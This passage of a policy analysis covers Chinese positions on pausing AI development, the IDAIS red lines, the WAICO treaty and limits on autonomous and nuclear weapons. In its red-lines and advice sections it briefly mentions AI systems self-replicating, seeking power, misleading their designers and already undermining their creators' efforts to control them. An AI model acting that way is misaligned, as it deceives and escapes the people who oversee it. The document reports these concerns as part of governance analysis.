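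Since the Party controls both newspapers, the interview shows that editors found this argument acceptable in print, at least for foreign readers, and that slowing down is not a forbidden subject in China. It does not show that the leadership agrees, and *China Daily* ran the excerpts as opinion, with a notice that the views were not necessarily its own. Seven months later the *Global Times* attacked Amodei's plan for a slowdown. The two pieces are compatible, since Zeng wanted a worldwide effort under an international institution and Amodei wanted to keep export controls on China.

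### Red lines drawn with Western scientists

Chinese scientists have gone into more detail in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings that Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell started in October 2023. At the first meeting, near Oxford, participants recommended red lines for AI systems. Developers would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with all its copies (quoted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*). This requirement resembles the stop button that Ambassador Zhang Jun had described three months earlier.

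In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists extended the idea to development. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) names five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself, or create systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction;
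- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Three of the five lines apply to what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross one before the system did any harm. To prevent this, governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and developers would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their domestic rules met a common standard.

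This amounts to a conditional halt, but it is unfinished because the signatories set no figure for the registration threshold and left the tests for each line to later work. Those tests matter because, without them, lawyers could argue for months over whether an event such as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused "equivalent harm".

Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng all signed, as did Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now heads a security research centre at Tsinghua. They accepted foreign audits of Chinese regulation and a threat to China's market access. No Chinese official has offered either. The scientists then presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The organisers, who had an interest in reporting a warm reception, did not name the officials.

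The scientists made related demands at later meetings. In Venice in September 2024, they asked for international agreements on AI emergencies and for research on verification. In Shanghai in July 2025, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and warned that some systems already undermined their creators' efforts to control them. In London in April 2026, they focused on misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that people with minimal technical skill could have some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The London signatories, including Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, asked for better safeguards, testing and protection of infrastructure but, in the university's summary, did not ask developers to stop.

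### Suspicion of American motives

Other Chinese scholars focus on who is asking for a halt. In a note on Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, Fudan University researchers pointed out that the company had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days earlier, shortly after investors valued it at $965 billion. They suggested that a reputation for safety helps to sell shares, and that Anthropic's figures on how fast its AI was improving also advertised its technical lead. They also thought it significant that Amodei had not signed the 2023 letter. In September, he said his reason was that the 2023 models were too weak to be worth a pause.

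They also doubted that a pause could work. A company could announce a pause and keep working in a private data centre, and the American military was moving advanced AI onto classified networks that no inspector would see. The technology might advance several generations while diplomats negotiated. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups would remain outside the agreement.

The last objection is weaker than it looks, because very few of those groups have enough chips to train a frontier model. The point about secrecy is much stronger, and Anthropic had largely conceded it. The timing of the share sale may explain why Anthropic spoke when it did, but it doesn't affect whether a verified pause would make people safer.

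The Fudan researchers mostly accuse Anthropic, rather than a country, of protecting its lead. They cite analysts who think a pause would keep new competitors out and so prolong the company's advantage. But they also write that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities", and that governments could use a pause without state enforcement as a rhetorical weapon against each other. They observe that Anthropic's two limits on military use both mainly protect Americans. A Chinese reader could reasonably ask why a company that helps American intelligence agencies should decide when everyone else stops.

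Scholars closer to the security services combine this distrust with worry about AI. Li Yan works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading national security think tank. Concordia AI reports that in a late 2025 interview she warned of losing control over self-learning systems and compared American technology policy toward China with Washington's earlier containment of the Soviet Union and Japan. She was not discussing a pause, but someone who holds both views would want to know how an American proposal affected China's position before considering its merits. According to Concordia AI, another scholar at the think tank listed developing AI more slowly than other countries among the risks to national security in a December 2024 essay. On that view, a slowdown by China alone would be a security risk.

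### The companies

No head of a Chinese AI company has campaigned for a slowdown as Amodei has. The closest is Zhang Peng of Zhipu, who signed the Beijing red lines. Tian Tian, the chief executive of RealAI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, also signed them. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed the Venice statement. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of the start-up 01.AI, was among the executives who heard the scientists present the red lines, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but his attendance does not show that he agreed with them.

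Zhipu has kept developing new models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* noted in September 2026 that the company had released GLM-5.3 in stages. A staged release initially limits who can use a model but does not slow its training. Zhipu's continued development is consistent with Zhang Peng's signature, because the red lines would stop only systems that cross them.

The 17 Chinese companies that signed the joint safety commitments of December 2024, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, agreed to manage risks by funding safety teams, testing their models and opening themselves to outside oversight. None of the commitments that Concordia AI lists concerns the pace of development. In the 2025 *Science* article on Chinese AI law, Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek and Fu Hongyu of Alibaba joined legal scholars in suggesting "a more cautious approach" to frontier models. They were concerned about extreme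 misuse of open-source systems and wanted developers to give better evidence of safety.

An early survey found similar preferences among people who work on large models. For the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), Zeng and three colleagues surveyed 566 people in China online within two weeks of the pause letter. About 33% supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed the one in the letter, and 30% thought a pause would have no effect. Of the respondents who worked on large models, 46% opposed the pause, but 81% wanted compulsory safety and ethics rules for every large model used in services to society. The survey is old and probably attracted people with strong opinions, so the exact figures matter little, but Chinese officials later expressed the same preference for rules over a pause.

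### From advice to policy

The advisers are worth taking seriously. Singer and colleagues explain that academics are often the main route by which new policy ideas reach Chinese leaders. In 2021, an advisory body that Xue chaired for the science ministry published ethical norms that called for AI to remain "always under human control". Two years later, China included human control in the Global AI Governance Initiative, and Xi used almost the same words as the norms in Shanghai in 2026.

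People close to the government have also read the IDAIS statements. Experts from Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, quoted a warning from the Venice meeting in their commentary on the first AI Safety Governance Framework. The kinds of behaviour that the scientists described in Shanghai in 2025 appeared in the framework's third version a year later. Concordia AI notes that Zeng also co-led the World Internet Conference report that recommended suspending risky experiments. China's internet regulator organises that conference.

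None of this proves that the scientists caused the changes. Officials had long wanted AI to be "controllable" for their own reasons, and advisers may choose language they know officials like. By 2026, TC260 could also read about misbehaving models in the companies' own reports.

The history of CnAISDA is the best reason to doubt that the advisers will bring about a halt. Several groups in Beijing and Shanghai had competed to become China's safety institute, and the result was a network that represents China abroad but has no evident power over Chinese developers. Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. Scientists who worry about extinction are useful for that purpose because foreign colleagues trust them, and Beijing can send them to meetings without adopting their proposals.

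Beijing also has advisers who want the opposite. Gao Wen, who like Zeng sits on a national advisory committee, puts development first. Anyone who predicts policy from Zeng's views needs a reason to ignore Gao's, which are closer to the Five-Year Plan.

So far, the advisers' warnings have entered official documents much more easily than their proposed limits. Xue's committee's language on human control appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative two years later. More than two years after the Beijing red lines were proposed, neither the agent policy nor Framework 3.0 requires a developer to stop training a model that crosses one.

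## The international institutions China proposes

The Chinese government wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance. It has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which any state can join. The Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 wanted an international audit of each country's AI rules, but none of the institutions China has proposed would conduct audits. Neither the UN nor WAICO can currently run a moratorium, and WAICO could do so only if its members agreed to far more than they have signed.

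### The United Nations as "main channel"

So far, most of the UN's work on AI has taken place in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. In August 2025 the Assembly set the terms for two new bodies in resolution 79/325. The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, two of them from China, serve in a personal capacity and summarise the research on AI's benefits and risks once a year. They may not prescribe policy, so they could report that a certain kind of training run is dangerous but not tell governments to ban it. The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is an annual meeting.

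The Dialogue first met in July 2026. According to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, which relays a Reuters report, the United States argued there that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. China presented its cheap open-source models as a public good that could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. In this account, neither government asked for a limit on training.

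Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, points out that the UN's current AI initiatives cannot lead to binding law and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty. The Security Council can bind every state and could in theory order a halt if it found that AI threatened international peace. But China and the United States each have a veto, so either could block it.

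### Four summits outside the UN

Governments have also discussed AI at a series of summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the declaration there. It took part in the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both China and the United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026.

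None of these texts limits training. The Seoul statement came closest, because the ministers who signed it agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI. A conditional halt would need such thresholds. China did not sign the statement, but this is only weak evidence that it objects to the thresholds, since governments stay out of joint statements for many reasons, including who drafted them.

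### The Action Plan and the white paper

The Chinese government set out its agenda in July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) calls AI a potential "international public good" that brings both opportunities and "unprecedented risk challenges". Most of its thirteen points deal with spreading AI, for example through infrastructure, data, industrial use and help for developing countries. It also endorses the two UN bodies, a month before the General Assembly settled their terms.

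On safety, the plan recommends risk assessment, testing, management by level of risk, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies. A treaty organisation could use all of these. But the plan does not specify the level of risk at which a developer should stop, and it is not binding, because it is the outcome document of a conference.

A year later, the tone was even more commercial. Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026) calls for an "enterprise-led, market-driven" system of innovation and a "new model of token economy" (tokens are the units of text by which companies bill for language model use). Its introduction calls for "urgent actions" on the uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power. Xi had asked the same conference to prevent loss of control, but the introduction lists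 technology ethics, data security and regulatory frameworks as the questions AI raises.

*More Just and Equitable Global Governance: China's Principles, Proposals and Actions*, the white paper of June 2026, carries more authority in China than either conference text. It places AI within a wider Chinese campaign to change how international institutions work. The State Council Information Office presented it at a press conference on 17 June, where, according to CGTN (2026), China announced that it was speeding up the creation of WAICO. CGTN described the organisation as a response to the Global South's call to bridge the "digital and intelligent divide".

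### Who joined WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025. Xi took up the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November. He hoped members would cooperate on development strategies, governance rules and technological standards, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO; before then, no country had publicly announced that it would join, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

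The Russian news site 360.ru listed the first signatories. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more that signed two weeks later.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
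| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Russia, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership. China is the only country in the table with companies near the frontier of AI. *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*, an opinion article in The Business Times, notes that none of the original 29 members was a G7 or European Union country.

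According to the Azerbaijani site Zerkalo.az, the Brussels news service Rapporteur reported in October that China had invited the European Commission to join and that the Commission had told national experts about the offer. The EU had already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI.

### What the agreement says

China's official description of WAICO is broad. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) calls it an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes the "healthy, orderly development" of AI.

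Magliveras goes through the main articles. Under Article 2, WAICO exists to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, bridge the divide between countries, and address AI's risks together. Article 3 restricts it to civilian AI and lists what it will do:

- match supply and demand for AI among the members;
- help members build up their AI skills and infrastructure;
- coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards;
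- encourage joint research and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global governance that converges with the UN's work;
- cooperate with other international organisations.

The third item is the most relevant to a halt, because a limit on training could be a governance rule or a technical standard. But to "coordinate" rules means to bring existing national rules closer together, and no member is yet known to have a rule that caps training.

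The organisation has two organs, a Council and a Secretariat. The Council makes decisions at plenary sessions, where at least two-thirds of all members must be present. It seeks consensus, but if every effort to reach it fails, a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting is enough.

This goes further than China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which asked for decisions by consensus. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and if only those 26 vote, 18 can carry a decision, which is fewer than half of the membership. Nothing in Magliveras's account gives China a veto. Members could therefore outvote the country that founded the organisation, though few would want to while China hosts the headquarters and offers them training and technology.

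Magliveras worries that WAICO could be very small, since the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. He calculates that with three members, a quorum would be two and a single vote could carry a decision. A single vote would be enough only if the other member present abstained, because one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. But he is right that such an organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

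### Money and obligations

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which sorts countries into ten classes plus one for the least developed. The Council can also consider a country's ability to pay. WAICO may earn revenue from projects and accept money from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve these outside contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes.

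Company donations would do little harm to a training programme in Nairobi, but they would be a serious problem for an inspectorate, because its largest donors might own the data centres it inspected. The Council could refuse such gifts under the existing rule, but members would then have to pay for the inspectors.

Paying the annual contribution is the only continuing duty of members that Magliveras describes in any detail. A member can leave with at least a year's notice but must still settle its debts. Kazakhstan's government also seems to have read the agreement as imposing few duties. It put the draft up for public comment before signing, and its AI ministry told citizens that joining would have no negative social, economic or legal consequences, according to Elgeldina in *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization*. A ministry could not easily have said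 this about an agreement to cap computing power and admit foreign inspectors.

### Ratification and the first meeting

On 6 November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, when the Standing Committee of its legislature approved it in a one-sentence decision carried by Xinhua. Three days later, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported, Guo Jiakun said that China would now get the organisation running and focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. He did not mention safety tests or limits.

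The state newspaper *Economic Daily* praised the speed of the decision in a commentary, arguing that AI is developing too fast for cooperation on governance to wait or be slow. Guo had made a similar argument in September.

The Russian broadcaster Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that Russia was next to accept the agreement. Its prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, had signed a decree accepting it, and the foreign ministry was to notify China, which keeps the official record of ratifications. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the date of both the decree and the agreement's entry into force. The date is more likely to be right for the decree, because the agreement needs three acceptances to enter into force. Russia's would be only the second, and no report names a third country.

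Representatives of the signatories had met in Beijing by mid-November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the meeting WAICO's first summit, but it was probably preparatory, since even Russia had not yet accepted the agreement. Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and said some other members liked the idea. They also asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models, and criticised technological restrictions and "unilateral coercive measures". If other members want the same things from WAICO, few in the Council will support a proposal to restrict computing power.

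### Supporters, critics and a rival offer

WAICO's supporters defend it mainly as a way to give more countries a say in governing AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and told the conference the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative, and President Tokayev of Kazakhstan thought it could become a leading institution for the future of AI.

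Guterres's argument is a reasonable objection to a plan in which two governments write the rules for everyone. But WAICO does not meet his standard either, because one country designed it and four-fifths of the world's states were not members in November.

*World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese research institute's defence of WAICO. The institute contrasts an inclusive, open-source path through WAICO with an American path of export controls and exclusive groups. This comparison leaves out a third possibility, an inclusive body that restricts dangerous AI for everyone.

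Outside analysts are more sceptical, but they disagree about what WAICO is for. Three of them give their views in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Slovak think tank CEIAS. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 thinks Beijing wants to make state control of information look like normal AI governance, partly by training officials and setting standards. Veronika Blablová, a CEIAS researcher, sees WAICO mostly as a way to package aid that China already gives bilaterally. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, considers it part of a strategy to make China's openly released models the global default.

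So far, Blablová's description fits the public evidence best, because Chinese officials' promises about WAICO concern training and practical projects, though the other descriptions may prove right later. She also thinks that Chinese models could spread Chinese norms as more people use them, and that WAICO could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing, since studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards) than comparable Western ones.

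Another theory, which Magliveras attributes to Arindrajit Basu, is that WAICO is a way to influence the UN. Basu wrote *China's Pivot on Global AI* for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, in May 2026. Magliveras adds that if the Scientific Panel had to draft a legal instrument on AI, it could hardly ignore rules WAICO had already produced. Basu's theory fits China's description of the UN as the main channel, because countries could agree on positions within WAICO and then defend them at the UN. But 38 votes out of 193 are far from a General Assembly majority, and Brazil or Indonesia will not necessarily vote with China on everything.

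The United States is also recruiting countries, through a statement called the AI Opportunity Partnership. It reportedly planned to send signatories a letter warning them against joining conflicting schemes, though it is unclear which schemes it would consider conflicting. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа reported that Lin Jian defended every country's right to choose its partners, opposed dividing countries into camps, and called for an end to zero-sum thinking.

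Kazakhstan has joined both the Chinese and American schemes. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai and the partnership statement in Washington. The Kazakh government's *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership* says the American scheme covers "pro-innovation regulation", private investment and access to computing, as well as minerals, energy and semiconductors. A country that joins both schemes can get training from one power and chips from the other. The competition also works against a halt, because each side attracts members by promising them more AI and would be less attractive if it began to ration computing power.

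### What a moratorium would need

To run a moratorium, governments need a way to define it and find out who is breaking it, which takes five functions. The table compares these functions with the institutions China supports, using Magliveras's account of the WAICO agreement.

| Function | UN Panel and Dialogue | Action Plan of 2025 | WAICO today | How WAICO could acquire it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
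| A defined limit | The Panel can describe dangers but cannot set a limit | Levels of risk, with no figure | May coordinate rules and standards; has set no limit | The Council adopts a threshold as a common standard |
| Reporting of computing power | None | Sharing of information about threats only | None | Members agree to report large training runs |
| Inspection | None | None | None | A further treaty in which members admit inspectors |
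| A finding of breach | None | None | None | A binding duty, and a body to judge whether a member has broken it |
| A sanction | None | None | None | Members agree on penalties, or the Security Council acts |

China's proposals begin to provide the first of the five functions but include little of the other four. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers all five, from a compute limit measured in FLOP to export controls. WAICO has a signed agreement, a headquarters and members from the developing world, all of which their coalition still lacks.

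A post by legal scholars on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, builds on China's 2025 proposal and argues for a stronger WAICO, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. It models this on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The governments that later signed in Shanghai kept some of the work on standards but left out the monitoring.

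### Could WAICO acquire these powers?

Setting a limit would be the easiest step. Suppose Kenya proposed that no member should train a model above 10²⁶ FLOP until the Scientific Panel had reported on the danger. The Council could discuss this as a governance rule, and 18 votes might be enough to adopt it. The agreement allows subsidiary bodies, so the Council could also set up a technical committee to receive reports about large training runs.

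It is doubtful that members would have to obey. Magliveras thinks WAICO might produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty. But an international organisation has only the powers its members have given it, expressly or by implication, and the functions he lists are coordinating, promoting and encouraging. A power to shut down a laboratory in Hangzhou would be hard to derive from these functions. The Council could more safely issue the limit as a recommendation.

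Inspection would require a separate agreement. The history of the IAEA suggests that such an agreement can give an existing organisation a much larger role once governments want it to. Governments founded the agency in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from 1970, later obliged most countries to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. But both superpowers of that time were IAEA members and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. WAICO includes only one of the two leading AI powers, and its members joined to get more of the technology.

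WAICO's restriction to civilian AI would also have to change. If China or Russia moved a training run to a military data centre, the run would fall outside WAICO's scope, even with the same model and chips. Inspectors without access to military sites could certify compliance only at civilian ones.

Withdrawal would matter more for a long halt than a short one. The notice period is at least a year, so a government that gave notice on the first day of a binding six-month pause would still be a member when the pause ended. Under a prohibition lasting decades, a government could leave after one year and legally resume training, unless the members had agreed on stricter terms.

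Beijing would find penalties the hardest function to accept, because it has long campaigned against sanctions imposed by individual countries or small groups. It objects much less to sanctions that the Security Council approves. WAICO's members could refer a violation to the Council, as the IAEA's board can, but China and the United States, the two countries most likely to train a forbidden model, could veto any penalties against themselves. The Council could still punish countries without a veto, such as Brazil or Kenya, for training one.

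## Bans and limits on military AI

WAICO deals only with civilian AI. China discusses military AI mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty ratified by 128 countries that bans or restricts particular weapons. There, China supports a ban on some autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. But it defines the weapons to be banned so narrowly that the ban may cover no real weapon, and its position on developing them is much weaker.

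### From a ban on use to five characteristics

In April 2018, Chinese diplomats told the CCW's group of governmental experts that they wanted a short protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. They said the ban would not cover development, so a country could still have designed, built and stored such weapons.

The CCW already contains a ban of roughly this kind. Its 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons outlaws the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not research or production. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) suggested following that example with an instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems". This wording does not mention use, so China may have widened its 2018 offer to include development, but its choice of the laser protocol as a model suggests that it had not.

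The delegation wanted to prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has these characteristics:

1. Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
3. Impossibility of termination: once it has started, nobody can stop it.
4. Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
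5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the laws of war, for example by distinguishing soldiers from civilians.

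### A munition that its operator can recall

Suppose an army launches a loitering munition, a drone with a warhead that circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it. This one finds enemy radars by their signals and attacks them without human approval, but its operator can call it back until the last few seconds.

The munition is lethal. It is doubtful whether it is autonomous in China's sense, because a person who can recall it still has some control during the task. It lacks the third characteristic because the operator can stop it. It also lacks the last two, because it attacks only radars and its software does not change in flight. It therefore has one of the five characteristics, perhaps two, and would stay legal.

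If the enemy jams the radio link, as is common in modern war, the operator can no longer recall the munition, and nobody controls it. The munition then falls into neither of China's two categories. It arguably has three of the five characteristics, still too few for the ban, but it no longer fits the description of an acceptable weapon, which people must be able to suspend at any time.

In the same round of talks, seven European countries, including France and Germany, proposed a simpler test. They would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons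 and those that directly target humans.

| Proposal | What it would ban | Recallable munition that hunts radars | Recallable munition that hunts people |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2022 | Weapons with all five characteristics | Legal, with national regulation | Legal if it can tell soldiers from civilians |
| Seven European countries | Lethal weapons completely outside human control | Legal, with regulation | Legal, with regulation |
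| Red Cross | Unpredictable weapons and those that target humans | Restricted | Banned |

### Is the definition too narrow?

Critics object that no army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because a machine that nobody can stop, that kills regardless of target and that develops in unexpected ways would endanger the side that launched it. If they are right, China's proposed ban would leave every useful autonomous weapon legal. The Chinese delegation wrote that the characteristics were "not limited to" these five, but if a weapon must have every characteristic on the list to be banned, adding more makes the ban narrower.

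In its paper, the delegation replies that a wider definition would bring in more disputes and make any result harder to reach. It also says that a weapon can be autonomous at one stage of an attack without killing indiscriminately, so a general ban could weaken legitimate defence and even peaceful uses of the technology. It adds that countries would still regulate the weapons not covered by the ban.

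Regulation would be a good answer if it were international, but China wants each country to decide on its own measures "based on their own national situation", so each army would in effect regulate itself. The reply about disputes is stronger, because governments have found it very hard to agree on any text. A ban can also be worth having before anyone wants the weapon, as with blinding lasers.

China asks countries only to "enhance self-restraint" in developing military AI. Ambassador Li Song was a little more pointed in December 2021, when he told a CCW conference that great powers especially should show restraint in developing AI weapons, according to the South China Morning Post. He also opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. Chinese diplomats repeated the call for restraint at the UN in October 2025 but included no limit that anyone could check, so any government can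 claim to be restrained already.

### Votes in New York

The UN General Assembly is a harder test of a government's position because states vote there and none can block a text alone. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved the first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023 by 164 votes to 5. China was one of eight countries that abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The resolution stressed that the problem was urgent and asked the Secretary-General to collect countries' views and write a report, but it did not ban any weapons.

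Russia voted against it and complained that it undermined the work in Geneva. China may have abstained for a similar reason, since it called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for these weapons in a later working paper (2025). The CCW decides by consensus, so China can block any text there.

The full Assembly adopted that resolution by 152 votes to 4 and another in December 2024 by 166 to 3. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reported that the second text left out treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. In October 2026, 163 states called in the First Committee for negotiations on an instrument, according to the Red Cross. It did not name them, so its count does not show whether China had dropped its reservations.

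China has been more supportive of broader texts on military AI. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States and Russia among the opponents. China neither voted against the proposal nor abstained, so it almost certainly voted in favour, though this required very little of it beyond agreeing to talk.

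### The summits on responsible military AI

Governments have also met outside the UN at summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China endorsed the general call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the more specific "blueprint for action" at the Seoul summit in September 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the final declaration, which about a third of the countries present supported.

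None of these texts is binding, so China was not avoiding a legal duty. The Seoul blueprint included human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Xi accepted that principle two months later when he met President Biden. Beijing's objection in Seoul must have been to something else, perhaps other parts of the text or the role of American allies in organising the summit.

### Two more years in Geneva

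In October 2025, China told the First Committee that it supported negotiating a binding instrument on autonomous weapons "when the conditions are mature". It said countries should first agree on a working description of the weapons and the scope of the rules (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons*, 2025).

Part of that condition was met eleven months later, when the CCW's experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of their chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting. China could have blocked the report but did not. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described it as a text by 128 countries that defines these weapons.

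At the CCW's review conference in November, Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries proposed to start negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The conference gave experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

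Press accounts do not name China among the opponents. China may have been willing to go further, or content to let Washington and Moscow take the blame. It was free to do either under its earlier condition, because it never said who decides when conditions are mature.

### Nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Xi and Biden reached an understanding that a person, not AI, must make the decision to use nuclear weapons. This understanding, which MIRI cites, has more authority than anything Chinese diplomats have said in Geneva.

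The understanding covers only that last decision and does not bar AI from the early-warning systems used to alert a president to incoming missiles. A leader who had ten minutes to decide and only an AI system's assessment to rely on would still comply with it. Neither country can inspect the other's command system to verify compliance. The promise was also easy to make, because a leader who let a machine start a nuclear war would be giving up his own power.

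In December 2025, the General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a broader version, a resolution demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. China was the only permanent member of the Security Council that did not, although it may have abstained.

These votes are an imperfect guide to a country's position. The United States voted against this text a year after an American president had accepted its central principle, although the administration had changed in between. China's abstention in 2023 likewise does not prove that it opposes rules on autonomous weapons.

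### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes his remarks, which use "SI", the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence.

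Bessent described the limit on military AI in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". He later spoke of both sides agreeing that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human.

These limits differ a great deal. If a general ordered an offensive and AI then chose each of a thousand targets without further approval, the last version would permit it because a human launched the operation, but the first would forbid it because choosing a target is a military decision. Whether the loitering munition is allowed also depends on which version applies. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

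In Xinhua's account, as relayed by the Global Times (2026), Xi said that China and the United States should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. Rediff (2026), an Indian news site, printed the two accounts one after the other without noting the difference.

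| | Bessent | Xinhua, as relayed by the Global Times |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Both presidents agreed | Xi said what both countries should do |
| Subject | Military decisions and operations | AI in general |
| Role of humans | Involved in decisions, or at least in major ones | AI always under human control |
| Trump's position | Agreed | Nothing reported on AI |

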